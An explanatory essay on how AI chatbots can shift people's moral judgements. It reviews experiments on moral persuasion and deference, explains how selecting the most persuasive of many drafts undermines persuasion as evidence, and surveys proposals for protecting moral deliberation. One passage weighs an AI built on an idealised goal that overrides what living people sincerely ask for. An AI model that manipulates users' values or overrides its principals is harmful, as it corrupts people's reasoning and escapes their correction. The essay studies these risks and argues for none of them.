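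The philosopher Anne Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that for many purposes we can identify the feature that worries us without defining manipulation. A detector could likewise report what it finds without judging whether a message is manipulative. It might show Daniel that none of the 25 facts concerns the cost of the power station. For the man with the mistaken belief, it might report that it can't establish who runs his health guide. People could accept such reports while disagreeing about what manipulation is, but someone would still have to choose which features to report.

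Carroll and colleagues see promise in asking people about their meta-preferences, their preferences about how their own preferences and behaviour should change. For example, a social network could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how their habits have changed. Ruth could tell an assistant to help her compare charges but not to change how much risk she is willing to take. A detector could then check whether the assistant followed that instruction, without anyone having to judge how much risk she ought to take.

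People's approval afterwards is weaker evidence, because successful manipulation may lead them to approve of its results. Wishes people state in advance avoid this problem, as long as nobody has already manipulated those people and the company collecting the wishes doesn't ignore the inconvenient ones. But advance wishes work less well for moral questions than for investments. Maria might have asked never to hear an argument against supporting her mother, and her assistant would have respected this even if the argument was true and she needed to hear it.

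## How could people keep reasoning well about morals?

Suppose the chatbot persuades Maria to stop paying for her mother's care. A year later she is sure she did the right thing. Her certainty is very little evidence that she was right, because she is judging the decision by the values the chatbot left her with. If Ruth buys the wrong fund, she can still recognise her loss, because the adviser changed only her beliefs about funds and she still wants more money. A moral argument can change both a person's choice and the standard she judges it by, and nobody has a list of correct answers that would show whether Maria's values got better or worse.

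### Chatbots that shift moral judgements

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One reasoned from rules, such as never deliberately harming an innocent person, and the other favoured whatever did the most good overall. The 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time, alone.

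In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone would produce a better result overall, so rules and outcomes pointed in different directions. In the other ten, the harm did too little good to justify it on either approach. This allowed the researchers to score each person's concern for outcomes and for rules separately:

outcome score = share of unjustified harms rejected − share of beneficial harms rejected

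rule score = share of beneficial harms rejected ÷ (1 − outcome score)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten unjustified harms and six of the ten beneficial ones has an outcome score of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a rule score of 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 0.86.

Each chatbot moved people towards its own approach. Right after the conversations, users of the rule-based chatbot had rule scores 0.90 standard deviations higher than the other group's, which put their average user above roughly 82% of that group. Users of the outcome-based chatbot had outcome scores 0.98 standard deviations higher. Two weeks later the gaps had shrunk by about 40% and 25%, to 0.53 and 0.73, though Lyu and colleagues call this decay slight. Participants saw the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

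In a second experiment, 274 Americans judged the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or with no help, then rated 11 policies that their local government might introduce, such as gun restrictions, mandatory vaccination and government surveillance. The rule-based chatbot raised people's rule scores, and people with higher rule scores were less willing to vote for any of the 11 policies, even though the chatbots had discussed only the dilemmas. Lyu and colleagues suggest that thinking in terms of rules makes people reluctant to endorse a change that might break one. The outcome-based chatbot had no consistent effect of this kind. The link between rule scores and policy support is statistical, so people with high rule scores may have opposed the policies for some other reason.

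If the result holds up, even a careful developer might change its users' principles by training its model to follow firm principles for safety. It might also change their votes, even if the model never mentions politics.

A chatbot may also be able to push the same person in both directions. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. The chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five. Low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of acts that people hadn't discussed in moral terms changed very little.

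The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle, which is a weakness in the design because extreme answers tend to drift that way when people answer a question twice, even if nobody argues with them. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation, but choosing the direction at random would have avoided the problem. They also say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, although the changes during that time were small enough to be chance.

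### Do people weigh the reasons?

Changing someone's moral views isn't necessarily bad. Maria learns something if she sees for herself that a reason is good. But if she adopts a view only because the chatbot recommended it, she hasn't learned anything and will need to ask again next time.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to tell these apart using everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who would pay $300. The first experiment, with 189 people, presented the same AI-written advice as the work of either ChatGPT or a philosopher. People trusted the philosopher more but were no more likely to follow his advice.

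In the second experiment, 490 people tried out an AI adviser before it commented on a dilemma. It gave some of them sensible answers and others absurd ones, such as telling a person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy three kinds of potted plant. The absurd answers destroyed people's trust in the adviser, but they didn't make its later moral advice detectably less persuasive.

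The third experiment varied the reasons. All 663 participants received a recommendation to take the selfish option, such as selling the laptop for $300. One group also got sensible reasons, another got only a bland restatement of the facts, and the third got nonsense about sentient laptops and aliens. The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points out of 100 towards the selfish option. Sensible reasons did not move them detectably further, and nonsense moved them about 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether moral advice seems good enough and, if it does, simply defer to it.

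The opposite happened with conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, the AI lost most of its effect when it had to argue without evidence or reasons. People may treat moral questions differently, but a simpler possible explanation is that the "sensible reasons" added very little, because the main reason for selling the laptop to the higher bidder is the extra $100, which everyone already knew about. A fairer test would use reasons that most people haven't thought of.

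Deferring to AI could also weaken people's reasoning over time. The best evidence comes from other subjects. In a trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised maths with or without GPT-4. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without GPT-4, but 17% worse in an exam that everyone took without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. We can't tell from the trial whether moral reasoning fades in the same way, since it is much less like a drilled skill.

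### When being convinced stops being evidence

People normally treat a convincing argument as a sign that its conclusion is true. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in the journal Philosophy & Technology, argues that if AI systems became far more persuasive than humans without becoming reliably truthful, people would lose their justification for beliefs they had formed by listening to arguments. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. For example, if you find out that a red lamp is shining on a wall, you can no longer judge the wall's colour by looking at it, although it may still be red.

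Suppose Maria considers 200 moral claims, half of them true, and an AI system argues for every one. It convinces her of 90% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones. A claim she now believes has a 90 in 170 chance of being true, or about 53%, compared with 50% before she heard the arguments.

| Who is arguing | True claims that convince her | False claims that convince her | Chance that a convincing claim is true |
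| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A friend with no special skill | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| A highly persuasive AI system | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| An AI system that can argue anything equally well | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The friend seldom convinces Maria, but she learns more when he does. She learns more from the highly persuasive system when it fails to convince her. This happens with 10 of the true claims and 20 of the false ones, so a claim that leaves her unconvinced has only a 33% chance of being true.

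An operator could make a chatbot's success in convincing people weaker evidence that its claims are true, just by selecting which replies to send. Suppose a single draft from a chatbot would convince Maria 40% of the time if its claim were true and 20% if it were false. If she was 50% confident in the claim beforehand, being convinced should raise her confidence to 67%. Now suppose the chatbot writes 12 drafts, and the operator can tell which would convince her and sends one of those. If each draft succeeds or fails independently, at least one will convince her 99.8% of the time for a true claim and 93% for a false one. Being convinced should then raise her confidence from 50% to only 52%, even though the chatbot writes no better than before.

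On factual questions, the truth still seems to have some advantage over falsehood. In the conspiracy experiments, shifts of at least 40 points were more than twice as common when the unsafeguarded AI debunked a theory as when it promoted one. After a shift that large, someone who had no idea beforehand which side was right should be about 70% confident in the side the AI took. Nobody can calculate this figure for moral arguments, because that would require knowing which moral claims are true.

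Maria might reply that she has checked each step of the argument, so she isn't relying on a feeling of being convinced. That would be a good reply if the argument were a mathematical proof, which software can also check. But to check a moral argument, she has to judge whether its premises are plausible, such as the premise that a stranger's life matters as much as her mother's comfort. A persuasive AI system could influence that judgement.

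The opposite mistake is to ignore all moral arguments. If everyone did this, nobody would listen to reformers. People are also likely to discount the arguments they dislike and accept the rest, and *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* warns that persuasive systems could make this motivated reasoning worse. The arithmetic also gives Maria no reason to favour her existing views, since she may have got those from persuasive people.

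Discounting the arguments a person hears can't make up for those she never hears. *Sophistry on steroids?*, an article on the ethics of persuasive AI, finds some worries about the technology overblown but takes very seriously the worry that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments" that people draw on in discussing moral and political issues. This could happen even if AI systems were only as persuasive as people, because they can produce so many more arguments.

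### Sheltering reflection from rivalry

Several researchers have suggested ways to protect moral reasoning. Their plans are closer to sketches than to policies, and most assume much more capable AI than we have today.

In 2021 Paul Christiano proposed separating deliberation from competition. Deliberation is how people, alone or together, work out what to believe and value. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. It distorts deliberation because it rewards people for adopting whichever views help them win.

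Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals who disagree about what a good society would be like. In Christiano's plan, each of them has an AI system that reliably does what its owner wants. The AI systems earn money, keep their owners safe and compete for them, while Alice and Bob take as long as they need to decide what they value. Alice and Bob then tell their AI systems how to use what the systems have gained. They could instead stop competing until they had settled their disagreement, but that is a lot to ask, because they would have to give up any economic activity that might put one of them ahead later.

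Christiano admits that persuasion doesn't fit neatly into this plan. Alice needs to talk to Bob, because he has experiences and arguments that she lacks. But he has a motive to tell her only what will win her over. They could reflect separately, perhaps for a very long time, but each might then suspect the other of using the time to prepare a manipulative case. They could also agree in advance to avoid certain kinds of manipulation. They should do this early, because Alice has less reason to make concessions once it is clear that she will be far more powerful.

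Wei Dai objected that competition may be what keeps human thinking sane. He suggested that modern standards of reasoning spread largely because societies adopted them to avoid conquest or catch up with richer neighbours. Without that pressure, a safe and comfortable community could gradually come to believe nonsense and keep believing it. Christiano agreed that competition is a useful check and found the idea of losing it a little frightening, but he saw little evidence that permanent decline would be widespread. Dai guessed that bad deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed about 20%, with half of that loss coming from mistakes the wisest people alive today could avoid.

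The plan can work even if manipulators refuse to take part, but only if Alice's AI system is strong enough to resist them and can recognise their arguments when Bob innocently repeats them. Nobody knows how to train an AI system to do that on moral questions. The plan also wouldn't protect people who lack a capable AI system of their own.

### Asking what people would think in better conditions

Wei Dai made a different proposal in 2018, starting from his suspicion that human values may fail in unfamiliar situations. An AI system that simply obeys people could therefore carry out the wishes of people whose values somebody has already corrupted. Dai has also asked for empirical research on how serious such "human safety problems" are.

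He imagined giving an AI system the ultimate goal of doing what a group of idealised people would want. These might be software copies of human brains, living together in a safe and familiar virtual world where nobody could manipulate them. The technology doesn't exist, and simulating their discussions would take far too much computation. The AI system would therefore start by learning from real people, as the best available evidence of what the idealised group would conclude. If manipulators later corrupted the real people, the system might by then be able to work out the idealised group's views without relying on real people.

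People in such a sheltered world might lack important experiences. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, for example, hadn't regarded waterboarding as torture, but quickly changed his mind when he underwent it. Defenders of the idea reply that idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views, once they were ready for it. But they might well avoid the most unpleasant ones, even when real people's fate depended on understanding those experiences.

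The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a more basic problem in a 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values. Somebody has to decide how long the idealised people reflect, whom they talk to and how far they may change their own minds. Different decisions could lead to different values, and the facts about Maria as she is now may not settle which version of her has the most authority. Suppose that, after a thousand years of reflection, one imagined Maria cares equally about everyone and another puts her family first. The real Maria still has to choose which of them to listen to. Imagining what she would think with more knowledge and time can still be useful to her, but more as advice than as a final answer.

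Dai's proposal would be very robust against some outsiders, because the AI system's goal would stay the same even if those outsiders manipulated every living person. But it assumes that a careful developer builds the system first, sets the goal correctly, and makes the system powerful enough that nobody can override it. The system might also refuse what living people sincerely asked for, and they would have no easy way to tell whether it was protecting them or had gone wrong.

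### Teaching AI to recognise a good argument

Dai also wants researchers to work out what philosophical reasoning is, and what makes it succeed on questions that no experiment or proof can settle. An AI system could then judge arguments by that standard, whether or not people find them convincing.

Training an AI philosopher by having professional philosophers score its arguments wouldn't help people reason well about morals, because the AI would learn to write whatever persuades philosophers. The developer could mix in questions with provable answers and penalise the AI each time it persuaded the philosophers of a wrong one. This might teach it to be right more often than it is persuasive. But it might learn to be careful only where somebody can check its answers, and nobody could tell whether the care it learned on logic questions had carried over to moral questions such as assisted dying.

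Dai also feared that AI would speed up technology, where results are easier to check, much more than philosophy. People would then face new moral questions faster than they could think them through. In one of his examples, a powerful computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to have feelings. The player has to decide whether she may switch it off, and whether it matters if she saves the game first or intends to resume it. Her moral instincts developed in a world without such creatures, so she has little reason to trust those instincts here.

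Philosophers have argued about ethics for thousands of years without agreeing on much, so it seems unlikely that researchers will soon explain how to reason about it well. Dai replied that this effort is a tiny fraction of the thinking that could be done, but he doubted that anyone would finish the work before somebody built an unsafe AI system. He also accepted that even a great deal of research might not produce a good explanation.

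A good account would help even against manipulators who refuse to take part in the project. A warden could use it to test any message, whoever sent it, and a manipulator could pass a sound test only by giving good arguments. But people would have to trust the test even when it rejected an argument they found completely convincing.

### Waiting before irreversible choices

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued for a "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophes that could end or permanently ruin its future. It would then take as long as it needed, possibly many generations, to debate what kind of future would be best, while ordinary life went on. It would wait until after this debate to make choices it couldn't undo, such as giving one set of values permanent control over the world.

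Waiting gives people some protection against persuasion that fades. In the contest with expert debaters, most of the AI system's effect had faded by five to ten months after a single conversation. The moral shifts that Lyu and colleagues measured were still substantial after two weeks, so waiting two weeks is probably not enough. Maria could keep paying for her mother's care for another six months, discuss the argument with people who reject it, and see whether it still convinces her. If the argument is right, though, some of the strangers she could have saved may die while she waits.

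A worldwide delay would be much harder to arrange. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that stopping everyone from making irreversible changes would take something like a world government, and that the people in charge might never agree that the period of reflection was over. A narrower rule might avoid some of this danger. Christiano is most inclined to restrict certain binding commitments that AI could make possible. For example, a law could stop people from instructing an AI system to enforce their current values forever. People could still act on their values today, but a manipulator who had changed those values couldn't make the change permanent.

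Both versions depend on somebody being able to stop the manipulators from acting, but the manipulators could still talk. A patient manipulator could keep repeating the same message throughout a reflection that lasted for generations, and it would then matter much less that the effect of each conversation fades.

### Was moral debate sound to begin with?

These plans are worthwhile only if human moral debate is worth protecting. Dai cast doubt on this in 2021, drawing on journalist Will Storr's book about the pursuit of status. Storr argues that people often adopt moral views, and punish those who disagree, because this earns them respect within their group. Members may then compete to be the strictest, until the group holds views that few of them would have reached alone. If people's values come from such contests, an AI system that faithfully served those values could make the results much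 worse.

The usual reply is that moral debate has also brought great improvements, such as the abolition of slavery. We judge abolition by the values it helped to give us, so Maria's problem arises here too. But abolition differs somewhat from her case, because abolitionists often appealed to standards that their opponents already accepted, such as the wrongness of separating a child from its mother, and described facts that their opponents had ignored. A person can recognise that kind of progress by the standards they held before the argument began.

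Researchers could study how well people reason about morals without deciding which moral conclusions are correct. They could randomly assign volunteers to discuss moral questions for several weeks with a chatbot that makes recommendations, a chatbot that only asks questions and explains both sides, or a group of other people. A month later, without help, the volunteers would explain a view they reject, and people who hold that view would judge whether the explanation was fair. The volunteers would also look for a contradiction researchers had hidden in an argument for their own side. If those who had received recommendations did worst, developers would have a reason to make their chatbots ask more questions and give fewer answers.
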